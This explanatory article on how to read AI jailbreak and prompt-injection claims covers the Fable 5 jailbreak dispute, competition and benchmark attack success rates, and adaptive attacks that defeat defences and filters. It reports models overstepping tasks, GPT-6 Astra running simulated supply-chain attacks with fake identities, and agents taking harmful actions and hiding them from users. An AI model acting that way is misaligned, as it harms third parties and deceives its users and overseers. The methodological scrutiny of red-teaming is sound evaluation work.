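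Anthropic replied that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons development or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said the outputs Fable 5 had produced contained only general information from public sources.

It is unusually hard to tell which system Pliny tested, because Fable 5 automatically hands requests in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity or biology to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. A user in a Fable 5 conversation could therefore receive an answer that Opus 4.8 wrote. This may explain the outputs that, according to Anthropic, didn't come from Fable 5, although SecurityWeek's report doesn't identify the other model. If so, the safeguards worked as designed. Pliny could fairly respond that the public uses the whole product, and that a harmful answer is harmful whichever model wrote it.

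The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a jailbreak. If it is any way to get an answer the model would normally refuse, Pliny probably had one, and Anthropic more or less conceded this when it said that people can coax nearly all models past their refusals. The screenshots didn't demonstrate a jailbreak under the stricter definition, which also requires defeating the classifiers and providing uplift. For instance, an answer about psychological manipulation is no evidence that a biology classifier failed. Anthropic later published a detailed list of the cybersecurity harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and are not meant to block, so readers can check a cybersecurity screenshot against it.

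Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) stated flatly that someone had bypassed the model's restriction on creating cyberattacks. Pliny's published evidence doesn't support that much confidence. SecurityWeek doesn't report how many attempts failed, and only Pliny and Anthropic had judged the outputs, each with a reputation at stake. Anthropic suspended access to the model on 12 June, so nobody else could try to repeat the result for more than two weeks.

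Anthropic's strongest evidence was a wider review of recent usage, which it said had found no sign of anyone getting past the safeguards to generate genuinely dangerous content. Outsiders couldn't check this either, because they didn't know how many conversations the company had reviewed or how it had searched them. If the review relied on classifiers similar to those protecting the model, it could have missed the same attacks they did. The company couldn't publish its customers' conversations, but it could have described the method or let an independent body inspect a sample.

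Later tests help only a little. Anthropic reports that CAISI examined both the original and the revised safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That includes the safeguards used at launch, but this is Anthropic's description of CAISI's view. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in July (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*), but Anthropic had added a new classifier by then. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, published in June, found that the models blocked nearly all attacks that only disguised a request, and that most successful attacks adapted to the model's replies. So it was possible to get some forbidden answers from Fable 5 in June, but it is still unknown whether Pliny got any that mattered.

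### A firm's count of eleven jailbreaks

0DIN, which pays researchers who report jailbreaks and sells a scanner for finding them, made a better-documented claim about the same model. Hall (2026) reported in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 jailbreaks from the firm's existing catalogue worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The same catalogue had produced 130 successes against Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 against Opus 4.8.

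The comparison with two older models is the best part of the post. Hall used it in a way that doesn't obviously help sales, by crediting Anthropic with a "genuinely low number" for a new flagship.

Hall doesn't say how many techniques are in the catalogue, so the 11 that worked can't be turned into a success rate. He also doesn't say what the jailbreaks obtained, how many times each was tried or who judged the answers. Without the 11 techniques or a description of the test, outsiders can't repeat it.

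The handover to Opus 4.8 also makes 0DIN's count for Fable 5 uncertain. One of 0DIN's attacks could easily have triggered a Fable 5 classifier and then got an answer from Opus 4.8, since 91 of the catalogue's jailbreaks worked on that model. Hall doesn't explain whether 0DIN would have counted this as a success against Fable 5. If it did, the number for Fable 5 alone could be lower than 11.

The count of 11 could also be too low. Hall says 0DIN completed its run before Anthropic suspended access, but also that the suspension cut testing short. If the firm tried the whole catalogue, 11 is the full count of old jailbreaks that worked. If it didn't, part of the fall from 91 to 11 is due to jailbreaks that were never tried. Either way, a catalogue of known jailbreaks measures how well a lab has dealt with old attacks, and resistance to new ones may be much worse.

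Hall also wrongly, or at least too confidently, attributed the US export controls to Pliny's viral post. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quotes the security expert Katie Moussouris, who traced the controls to work reported by Amazon, in which other researchers had asked the model to "fix this code". This doesn't affect the count of 11, but it does affect the headline, which depends on Pliny's jailbreak being the reason the model was taken off the market.

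### Claims about GPT-6 Astra

A different kind of launch claim, easily confused with a jailbreak, appeared with the models of autumn 2026. In late September, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that OpenAI's new model had created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's programs depend on. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* covered the same behaviour. Socket sells protection against malicious open-source code, so the subject suited its business, but it relied on tests by others.

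The original source is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), and it answers most of the seven questions. AISI, which has no product to sell, tested Astra before its release with the cybersecurity classifiers turned off, to measure what the model would attempt if nothing intervened. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so no real project was at risk. AISI found that Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, and published a technical report.

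AISI asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, and it went beyond the task without anyone jailbreaking it. This is a serious result about the model's own behaviour, but it doesn't measure how easily a criminal could get past Astra's safeguards. The 29.2% figure also doesn't predict how often the released product would go beyond its task in ordinary use, with its classifiers on.

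How Astra compares with Sol depends heavily on the test. Socket quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. AISI's simulations ranked the two models in the opposite order. Both results could be correct because the scenarios differed, but a buyer who saw only one of them would be misled.

OpenAI's claims about jailbreaks need the same checks as a testing firm's. OpenAI says that Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than Sol, including over longer tasks. It bases this on offline tests and on jailbreak testing by its own staff and outsiders. It also reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and attacked the model with its latest automated tools. OpenAI therefore compared Astra with Sol and tried both old and new attacks, which is more than NeuralTrust or Tenable did in August 2025. But outsiders can't repeat the tests that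 used OpenAI's internal attackers, and OpenAI sells the model it tested.

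## How to read and compare attack success rates

One model can have several attack success rates, all of them correct. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The model gave harmful help on 0.3% of requests that simply asked for help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. When the testers used the same short piece of text each time, the rate rose to as much as 99.4%.

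A publisher could honestly report either number. The 0.3% rate applies to someone who makes no effort to get past the safeguards, and the 99.4% rate to someone who has found one trick or copied it, which takes no skill. FAR.AI had reported a similar weakness in DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May, and pointed out in *Security Stress Test* that a developer can't fix downloaded copies of a model. The higher figure is therefore probably the better guide to risk for a downloadable model.

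An attack success rate depends on the strength of the attack and on the testers' choice of requests, number of tries, number of turns in each conversation, model settings and judge. Most of these choices can change the rate by tens of percentage points.

### How the attempt budget changes a rate

Real attackers can usually try again after a refusal, so some testers report results for several attempt budgets. On Gray Swan's benchmark in November 2025, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates as high as 92%. The attacks were unusually strong because Gray Swan took them from its arena and kept those that had worked on several models, according to Anthropic's Opus 4.5 system card.

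In the simplest model of repeated tries, each try has the same chance of success, p, and no try affects another. The chance that one try fails is 1 − p, so the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.047, the formula gives about 38% for ten tries and 99% for a hundred. The prediction for ten is fairly close to what Gray Swan measured, but the one for a hundred is far too high.

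The formula fails because 4.7% is an average over many scenarios, some easy to attack and some very hard. In a made-up example, each try has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the other 37%. The average for one try is still 4.7%. Ten tries would break just over half of the vulnerable scenarios and a hundred would break practically all of them, so further tries would add almost nothing.

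| Tries | Measured | Formula with p = 4.7% | Made-up mixture |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The real scenarios surely vary more than this. But any mixture of easy and hard scenarios makes the result lower than the formula predicts, so the formula gives an upper limit rather than an estimate. Repeating similar attacks also lowers the result, because a model that has resisted an attack will probably resist a close copy of it.

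Readers therefore can't work out the rate for one budget from the rate for another. Applied in reverse to the 63% rate at a hundred tries, the formula gives about 1% for a single try, less than a quarter of the measured rate. The remaining scenarios aren't necessarily safe either, since attacks on some of them might succeed on the two-hundredth try.

The relevant number of tries depends on the attacker. Someone who hides instructions on a public web page gets a new try whenever an agent reads the page, so the success rate over a hundred tries is more relevant than the rate for one. Someone who uses an account the lab monitors to ask for help with a weapon may get only a few tries before the lab steps in.

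By July 2026 the published rates were much lower, but the test had also changed. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% with one try and 2.0% within 15. The previous model, Opus 4.8, had rates of 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 tries, the rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from a newer benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. The new benchmark replaced the older one because Claude models had nearly reached the top score.

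Anthropic's attack success rates of 63% and, eight months later, 2% can't be compared directly, because the later test allowed 15 tries instead of 100 and used different scenarios and attacks. The comparison between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is much sounder because both models took the same test with the same number of tries, though Anthropic helped design it.

Readers need the attack budget and sample size to interpret even a success rate of zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. This is an excellent result, but if attacks really worked in 2.3% of scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no successes about one time in twenty. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier warnings that small evaluations give wide margins of error and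 unreliable comparisons, and applies them to cases like this, where successful attacks are rare.

Rates are also sometimes reported for the wrong test. VentureBeat attributed rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% for Opus 4.5 to coding environments. Anthropic's table for coding gives 0.7% for one attempt and 17.5% for 200, with even lower rates when the model reasons at length before answering. A company relying on the article to choose a coding agent would have thought Opus 4.5 was much easier to hijack than it was in the coding test.

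### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) borrows two conditions from the social sciences for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each estimate must be accurate. The paper illustrates the first condition with a medical example. If more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on an old one, that does not show the new drug is better, however many patients took part.

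A well-known study of two jailbreak methods reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for a rival against the same Llama 2 model, but it measured the two rates differently. For its own method, the study collected 392 answers to each request and counted a success if the highest-scoring answer was harmful. For the rival, it judged only one answer per request. A request that works just 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

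Chouldechova and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, tested repetition without a jailbreak. They sent plain harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. An earlier study had tried 17 jailbreak methods on the same model with about the same budget. The best reached 88%, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable, and Llama 2 is an old model. Still, a testing firm that announces a new jailbreak after many tries should show that it works better than repeating the plain request.

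The denominator can differ as well. In research, an attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests that the attacker eventually got answered, not the share of attempts that worked. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, for example, covers 7,826 harmful requests but hundreds of thousands of attempts, so the two rates can be very different.

Anthropic used a third denominator when it tested browser agents. It gave an attacker 100 tries in each environment, then reported successes as a share of all the attacks the model encountered. With improved safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.5 was 1.4%. If each attack had a 1.4% chance of success and the model encountered all 100, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about three-quarters of the environments. If the successes came from a few weak environments, the attacker would have failed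 in nearly all the others. A buyer would want to know which happened but can't tell from the 1.4% alone.

A firm that only wants to show that an attack is possible needs just one verified success, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge. Their conditions apply once the firm uses success rates to claim that one model is safer than another or that one attack is better.

### Why near-zero rates did not survive attackers who adapted

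Developers of defences often test them on a fixed set of known attacks, and many have reported attack success rates close to zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Schulhoff co-wrote, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 such defences with adaptive attacks and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injected instructions, rose from 2% on the fixed test to 96% with adaptive attacks. Against two other defences, which use formatting or repetition to keep the model's attention on the user's task, the rate rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%.

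The attackers, sometimes people and sometimes a program, repeatedly proposed a prompt, tried it, scored the result and used the score to write a better one. They didn't need a new kind of attack. A fixed test leaves out this process. Its attacks worked on some earlier model, and nobody revises them when they fail on the new one.

The developers had often also used known attacks to build the defence, either as training examples or to tune its instructions. A low attack success rate therefore shows mainly that the defence blocks attacks similar to those used to build it. That would be a partial success in most areas of machine learning, where future inputs tend to resemble the training data, but attackers look for inputs that the data didn't cover.

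Separate filters had the same problem. Nasr and colleagues tested four, and got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office instructions, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate work. The filters could still be useful against careless attackers.

Success rates also depend on what the attacker knows about the defence. One defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy task and checks whether it takes the same actions. An automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% of the time with information about how it worked.

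These high rates don't predict what an ordinary criminal would achieve. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers large amounts of computing power, and in the tests of filters the attacking program had access to the filter's confidence scores. They wanted to find out whether anyone could break each defence, not to estimate the cost, as FAR.AI does in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The 2% and 96% rates for MetaSecAlign are perhaps best read as the results for a lazy attacker and a very determined one.

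People can also succeed where automated attacks fail. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 people and compared their results with those of an automated search on a selection of scenarios. The search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded in each scenario. A firm that reports a low rate from its automated tool has therefore shown only that the tool rarely succeeded. For the same reason, Nasr and colleagues say that a test can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

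### Single-turn and multi-turn tests

In a single-turn test, the attacker sends one prompt and the judge looks at one answer. In a multi-turn test, the attacker can continue the conversation, rewording a refused request or approaching it gradually. Most popular safety benchmarks are single-turn, partly because single-turn tests are cheaper to run and easier to repeat.

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared the two kinds of test for Cisco, which sells AI security products. They covered 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model faced 2,006 single prompts, and together the models faced 6,986 multi-turn attacks. These are some of the attack success rates, in order of the single-turn result:

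| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The models rank very differently on single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning looked equally weak on single prompts, but in the multi-turn test Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models and Grok had the highest. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were almost level on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks worked more than twice as often on GPT-5.4 as on Claude Opus 4.5. Single-turn rates would therefore tell a buyer little about a chatbot meant for long conversations.

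Three Amazon models, however, had multi-turn rates 26 to 35 points lower than their single-turn rates. This is odd, because an attacker who can continue a conversation should do at least as well as one who has to stop after the first prompt, provided that both start with the same request. The two tests must therefore have differed in something besides the number of turns, most likely the requests. Conley and Chang list hate speech, profanity and specialised advice as the weakest subjects in the single-turn test, but report the multi-turn results under different headings, such as murder and bomb threats. It is reasonable to compare models within either column, but the difference between a model's two rates doesn't reliably measure the effect of extra turns.

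Small differences in the multi-turn column, such as 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 13.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, are not enough to rank the models. Each model faced about 470 attacks, which gives a margin of error of roughly three points either way for a rate near 12%. The true margin is wider, because the attacks came from only about 100 conversations per model, and attacks within one conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together.

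Conley and Chang acknowledge other limits. They tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a finished product would have. Cisco's team had chosen many of the prompts because they were known to work, so the rates don't estimate how often ordinary use goes wrong. Conley and Chang also used the success labels already in Cisco's data, without judging the answers again or giving an error rate for the labels.

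They recommend that buyers ask vendors for both kinds of rate or commission independent multi-turn tests. The advice is sound for anyone whose product holds conversations, although security companies earn money from such tests. Buyers should also expect multi-turn results to vary between testers. According to VentureBeat, Promptfoo, a maker of AI testing tools, measured attack success rates against GPT-5.2 of 4.3% at baseline and 78.5% in multi-turn attacks. Cisco's figures for the same model were 4.7% and 23.5%. The baseline rates were close, but the multi-turn rates differed more than threefold, probably because there are many more ways to design a multi-turn attack.

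### How requests and settings move the rate

Some collections of "harmful" requests include many that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks, all written to break the usage policies of major AI companies. One asked how the subscription model of adult websites works. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, was borderline in seven and was clearly allowed in two. The original paper had reported a success rate of over 80% in this category as evidence that OpenAI's models broke the company's own rules.

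Warning signs are easy to spot if the publisher gives a baseline. In that comparison, even the most resistant model answered 31% of the requests without a jailbreak. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests were harmless, and reading a few of them would show which. FAR.AI's baseline of 0.3% for Kimi K3.1 Pro is reassuring in this respect, because the model treated nearly all the requests as harmful.

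Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Cisco's two Grok entries are the same model with reasoning switched on or off, and their multi-turn rates differ by 45 points. According to its system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic sent 49 malicious requests, ten times each, to the model in its coding tool. The model complied about 22% of the time without extra protection, and less than 3% of the time with an expanded system prompt and a reminder to check files for malicious content.

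A low attack success rate tells you little if the model refuses everything. Anthropic ran the same test with 61 legitimate or dual-use requests, such as analysing the results of a security test. Opus 4.5 completed 93% of these without the extra instructions and 97% with them, so the instructions didn't make it less helpful. Few testing firms publish this completion rate, although a client who buys a guardrail will notice false alarms long before any attack.

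Converting success rates back into counts helps show whether a difference could be chance, including when safeguards seem to make matters worse. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on computer-use tasks, giving an adaptive attacker 200 tries. The success rate was 85.7% without safeguards and 92.9% with them. All the 200-try figures in that table are multiples of one-fourteenth, so there were probably only 14 scenarios. The increase would then be one extra scenario, which could easily be chance.

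### Errors by automated judges

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a real success, or it can count a failed attack as a success. The rate it reports will on average be

reported rate = c × a + f × (1 − a),

where a is the true success rate, c is the share of real successes that the judge catches and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge can create a difference between two equally safe models. In their example, half of the attacks on each model truly succeed, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each. Out of 100 attacks on the first model, the judge catches 38 of the 50 successes and wrongly counts 8 of the 50 failures as successes, so the reported success rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 45 and wrongly counts 15, so the reported rate is 60%. Publishing the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't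 reveal the problem, because it is the same for both models.

Counting failed attacks as successes distorts the success rate most when real successes are rare, as they now are for the best models. Suppose 1% of attacks work, and the judge correctly identifies 90% of successes but counts 3% of failures as successes. The reported success rate will be about 3.9%, and roughly three-quarters of those successes will be false. Making more attempts worsens the problem. If the errors are independent, the same judge has a 95% chance of reporting at least one false success in 100 attempts, even against a model that nobody can break.

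Judges treat models differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two automated judges often mistook Claude 2.1's way of declining for a harmful answer, but rarely made that mistake with other models. They also cite evidence that models acting as judges favour their own output. Judges' errors also depend on the type of attack, since some attacks make the model produce nonsense that a judge then counts as compliance.

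A judge that looks mainly for refusals can count a successful attack as a failure. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point uses the term "hedged compliance" for an answer that begins with a refusal but then supplies the requested content. A simple program that searches for an apology would score that answer as safe. Publishers need to state what they count as a successful attack, particularly for partial answers.

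An automated attacker that is rewarded whenever the judge reports a success may learn to fool the judge instead of breaking the model, even if nobody intended this. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason. The panel of judges in the study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 must also have removed many false successes. But the panel reviewed only attacks that the first judge had marked as successes, so it couldn't recover real ones that the first judge missed, and the resulting rate is more likely to be too low than too high.

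Anthropic chose the opposite bias for its browser tests. It says its judge sometimes counts failed attacks as successes but misses almost none that worked, so the published rate should, if anything, be too high. That is sensible for a lab testing its own model. A testing firm that sells protection has an incentive to report high rates, so it should worry more about failed attacks counted as successes. Either kind of publisher can estimate both errors by having people check a random sample of answers from each model, including answers the judge scored as refusals.

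### What a published rate must state

A reader can't interpret a rate, or compare it with another, without at least the following:

- the exact model version, the test date, the system prompt and settings, and which safeguards were on
- how many requests the testers used, on what subjects, and how often the model answered them with no attack
- whether the attack was fixed or adapted to this model, and what the attacker knew about the defences
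- how many tries the attacker had per request and how many turns per try
- the number of successes and what they are a share of (requests, tries, conversations or attacks encountered), with a margin of error
- who or what judged success, by what definition, and how often the judge was wrong in each direction on this model

All of this fits in a short paragraph and reveals nothing that would help an attacker. Here is a made-up example: "On 3 March we tested version 2 of the model through the developer interface, with no system prompt and the lab's classifiers on. We used 200 requests for help with cyberattacks. The model answered one of them when asked directly. An automated attacker that adapted to the model's replies, but knew nothing about the classifiers, had 25 tries per request and up to ten turns per try. It got complete answers to 18 requests (9%, 95% interval 6% to 14%), 3 of them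 on the first try. A model judged the answers. Two people checked 300 of them and found that the judge had missed 4% of the real successes and wrongly counted 1% of the failures as successes."

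## How to run or read a public attack competition

The organiser of an attack competition has a record of the attacks that failed, which testing firms seldom publish. Everyone attacks through the same website, so the organiser can count every attempt on every model. Gray Swan has published detailed results from two large competitions, both about AI agents. The first ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with AISI as its main sponsor and judging partner, and Gray Swan (2025) released the totals a month later. The second lasted three weeks, and Dziemian (2026) announced its results in March 2026 in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*.

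| | Spring 2025 | Published March 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Participants | nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts (chats) | 1,797,957 | 271,588 |
| Successes | 62,137 | 8,648 |
| Successes per chat | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Range across models | 1.47% to 6.49% | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

A chat is one attempt on one model. Participants in the second competition submitted 67,634 of their chats, about a quarter, for judging, so the success rate was 3.2% per chat but 12.8% per submission. The rate per chat is the better guide to how much work a success took, because the rate per submission depends partly on how well the attackers recognised a winning chat. A group that submitted only near-certain successes would raise the rate per submission even if the models were no weaker.

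The models and scenarios changed between the two competitions, and the second defined success more strictly, so the similar rates of 3.5% and 3.2% don't mean that agents were equally vulnerable in both years.

### Five figures from one competition

The 2025 competition produced at least five published figures:

| Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | the share of scenarios in which at least one attack beat the model |
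| 1.47% to 6.49% | successes per chat, for each model |
| 12.7% | an average success rate with no stated denominator |
| one violation in 25 chats | successes per chat, for all models together |
| 20% to 60% | the share of scenarios broken on the first try, using attacks already known to work |

The 100% figure comes from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the academic paper on the competition. Participants beat every model in every scenario, so The Decoder's headline, *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, understates the result.

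The result is less surprising given that each combination of model and scenario faced almost 1,900 attempts on average. Even a weakness that only one attempt in 500 could exploit would very probably have turned up. A figure of 100% for every model also doesn't help anyone choose between them.

Individual participants could break the models on their own, though. The top five tied on 924 "unique breaks", which count each combination of model and scenario once per person. Since 924 is 21 times 44, each had probably beaten 21 models in all 44 scenarios. For a buyer worried about one skilled and patient attacker, that matters more than the 100% figure.

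Success rates per chat do distinguish the models. Participants needed about 68 chats for each success against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on, more than four times the roughly 15 they needed against Llama 3.3 70B.

The 12.7% can't be an average of these rates, because the highest of them is 6.49%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* doesn't explain the difference. The 12.7% might be a rate per submission, since the 2026 competition's rate per submission was very similar, but this is a guess. The Decoder reported the 12.7% as the average success rate of the attacks, beside a chart on which no model reached 7%.

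In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about Gray Swan's work, Zou (2025) put the rate at one violation in 25 chats. The published totals give one in 29, and an unweighted average of the 22 models' rates gives one in 27. Zou's own round numbers, 60,000 violations in more than 2 million chats, give at most one in 33. The exaggeration is small and may just be rounding, but a journalist should still use one in 29 or, better, the range across models.

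### Scenarios

Gray Swan built each 2025 scenario around a simulated agent with a job, some tools and written rules. For example, a medical clerk had to keep patients' records private, and a sales agent was not allowed to sell insulin above a regulated price. A few rules were much less important: one agent had to avoid speaking French, and a homework helper was not supposed to finish a student's whole assignment. The 62,137 "policy violations" include both kinds, so a reader who cares about serious harm needs the results by scenario.

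The 2025 scenarios also included two kinds of attack. In some, participants attacked the agent directly as its user. In others, they used indirect prompt injection, for instance through a calendar listing or a CV. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. Both rates come from the same table as the unexplained 12.7%, so the gap between them is more informative than either rate alone.

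The 2026 competition covered only indirect prompt injection against agents that use tools such as email, coding agents, and agents that operate a computer through its screen. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of chats with tool-using agents but only 2.5% of chats with coding agents. The organisers suspect realism explains some of the difference, because they built the coding scenarios from transcripts of real sessions, which may resemble the models' safety training more closely than a simulated inbox does. If so, artificial scenarios overstate how vulnerable agents are.

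In the 2026 competition, an attack counted only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid this from the user. The rule makes sense because hidden attacks are more dangerous, but it makes the published rates lower than the rates of harmful action, which many readers will assume they show. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of chats and met the concealment requirements in about 53% of those, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 met the concealment requirements in only 24% of the chats where it took the harmful action, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of all chats. The 16% and 2% figures are more relevant to a company that wants to avoid harm such as deleted files, whether or not the agent hides it.

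### What attackers can see

Participants in 2026 saw the whole conversation, including the user's request, and knew which action they had to cause. They also got scores and could try again. Someone who plants instructions on a real web page usually doesn't know what the agent's user will ask or which tools the agent has.

Generous conditions for attackers give researchers more successful attacks to study. Opus 4.5 failed in only about 60 of roughly 12,000 chats, and under realistic restrictions the organisers might have recorded almost no successes against it. But the resulting success rates apply to an unusually well-informed attacker, and the organisers call them an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single injection.

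Competition results are an upper bound only for attackers with similar methods. A criminal could use automated tools, but Gray Swan forbids them throughout its arena, so participants have to write every attack by hand. A criminal could also attack in several stages, which the 2026 competition excluded.

The tests also left out some defences, because the organisers asked vendors to switch off any separate filters and mostly ran the models without reasoning. Nobody can say which way the missing reasoning moved the results. In 2025, reasoning made little difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a rate of 1.47% with it and 1.61% without. Anthropic later found much bigger effects in its own tests of Claude Opus 4.8, where reasoning cut the success rate of injections from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding tasks but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in a browser.

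For these reasons, the organisers warn readers not to treat the absolute rates as measures of security in real deployments. Dziemian is less careful in Gray Swan's announcement, arguing that a rate of 0.5% is worrying because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But the 0.5% is a share of deliberate attacks, and most emails aren't attacks, so multiplying it by all the inputs an agent reads would overstate the number of hijackings.

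### Prizes

Prizes determine where people put their effort. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the rules for 2025, divided the money like this:

- $86,000 for the participants who beat the most combinations of model and scenario
- $45,000 shared out among successful attacks
- $25,800 for being the first to beat a given model in all of a week's new scenarios
- $10,000 for finding harmless requests that the models refused
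- $5,000 for newcomers' first successes

Participants earned no extra points for beating the same model twice in the same scenario. This encouraged them to move on once they had succeeded, and probably explains why the most resistant models received so many chats. The three best Claude models each received around 100,000 or more, while the three weakest models received between 57,000 and 76,000. However, the rule also gave participants little reason to check whether an attack worked reliably.

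The $10,000 for needless refusals is worth copying. Without something like it, a model that refuses everything would win.

Public competitions are a cheap way to collect attacks. Prize money was about $2.80 per successful attack in 2025 and $4.60 in 2026, not counting the cost of running the models and paying staff. Prizes this small may not attract people who can earn more elsewhere, and the results can't show what those people would have found.

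In 2026, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the figure of 464 participants overstates how many people tested the models thoroughly. The number of attempts also differed between models, with about 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 on Opus 4.5. The organisers found no sign that more people had targeted the models with the highest success rates, and that difference in attempts is too small to explain a seventeenfold difference in the success rate per attempt.

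It could explain part of the difference in the number of scenarios broken. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scored scenarios (the other four belonged to a pilot round) and Opus 4.5 in 13. They made only a few hundred attempts, on average, at each of the 24 scenarios in which they failed to break Opus 4.5. They would probably have succeeded in some of those if the competition had lasted another month.

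### Hidden model names

In both competitions, participants attacked models without knowing which they were. In 2025 the models had code names taken from stars and constellations, and anyone who tried to identify one risked disqualification. Hiding the models' names makes it harder to look up published attacks on a particular model, and stops participants from all attacking the most famous one to impress people more.

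Gray Swan named most of the models afterwards but kept seven anonymous at the labs' request. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* lists Google DeepMind and Amazon among the labs whose models took part, yet no model from either appears by name in Gray Swan's table. Their models must therefore be among the seven, whose rates ran from 2.99% to 4.64%, so a buyer considering Gemini in May 2025 could not find its individual rate in the results of the biggest competition of its kind.

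Some of the 22 models were not yet public, which is a fair reason to withhold their names. An organiser could agree in advance to name such a model once the lab releases it. If labs can decide whether to be named after seeing the scores, readers have reason to suspect that the unnamed models did badly, although none of the seven here was among the three worst. All 13 models in the 2026 results are named.

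### Judging

Gray Swan used two kinds of automated judge in 2025, separately or together. Simple programs checked for definite actions, such as a change to another user's record. Where success depended on meaning, three AI models read the conversation and decided by majority vote.

Participants could appeal when the judges rejected an attack. A stronger model reviewed the case first, and if it also rejected the attack, the participant could ask for a review by a person at AISI. This is a better procedure than most testing firms describe. But participants only appeal decisions that cost them money, so nobody had a reason to challenge an attack the judges wrongly accepted, and appeals could only increase the number of successes.

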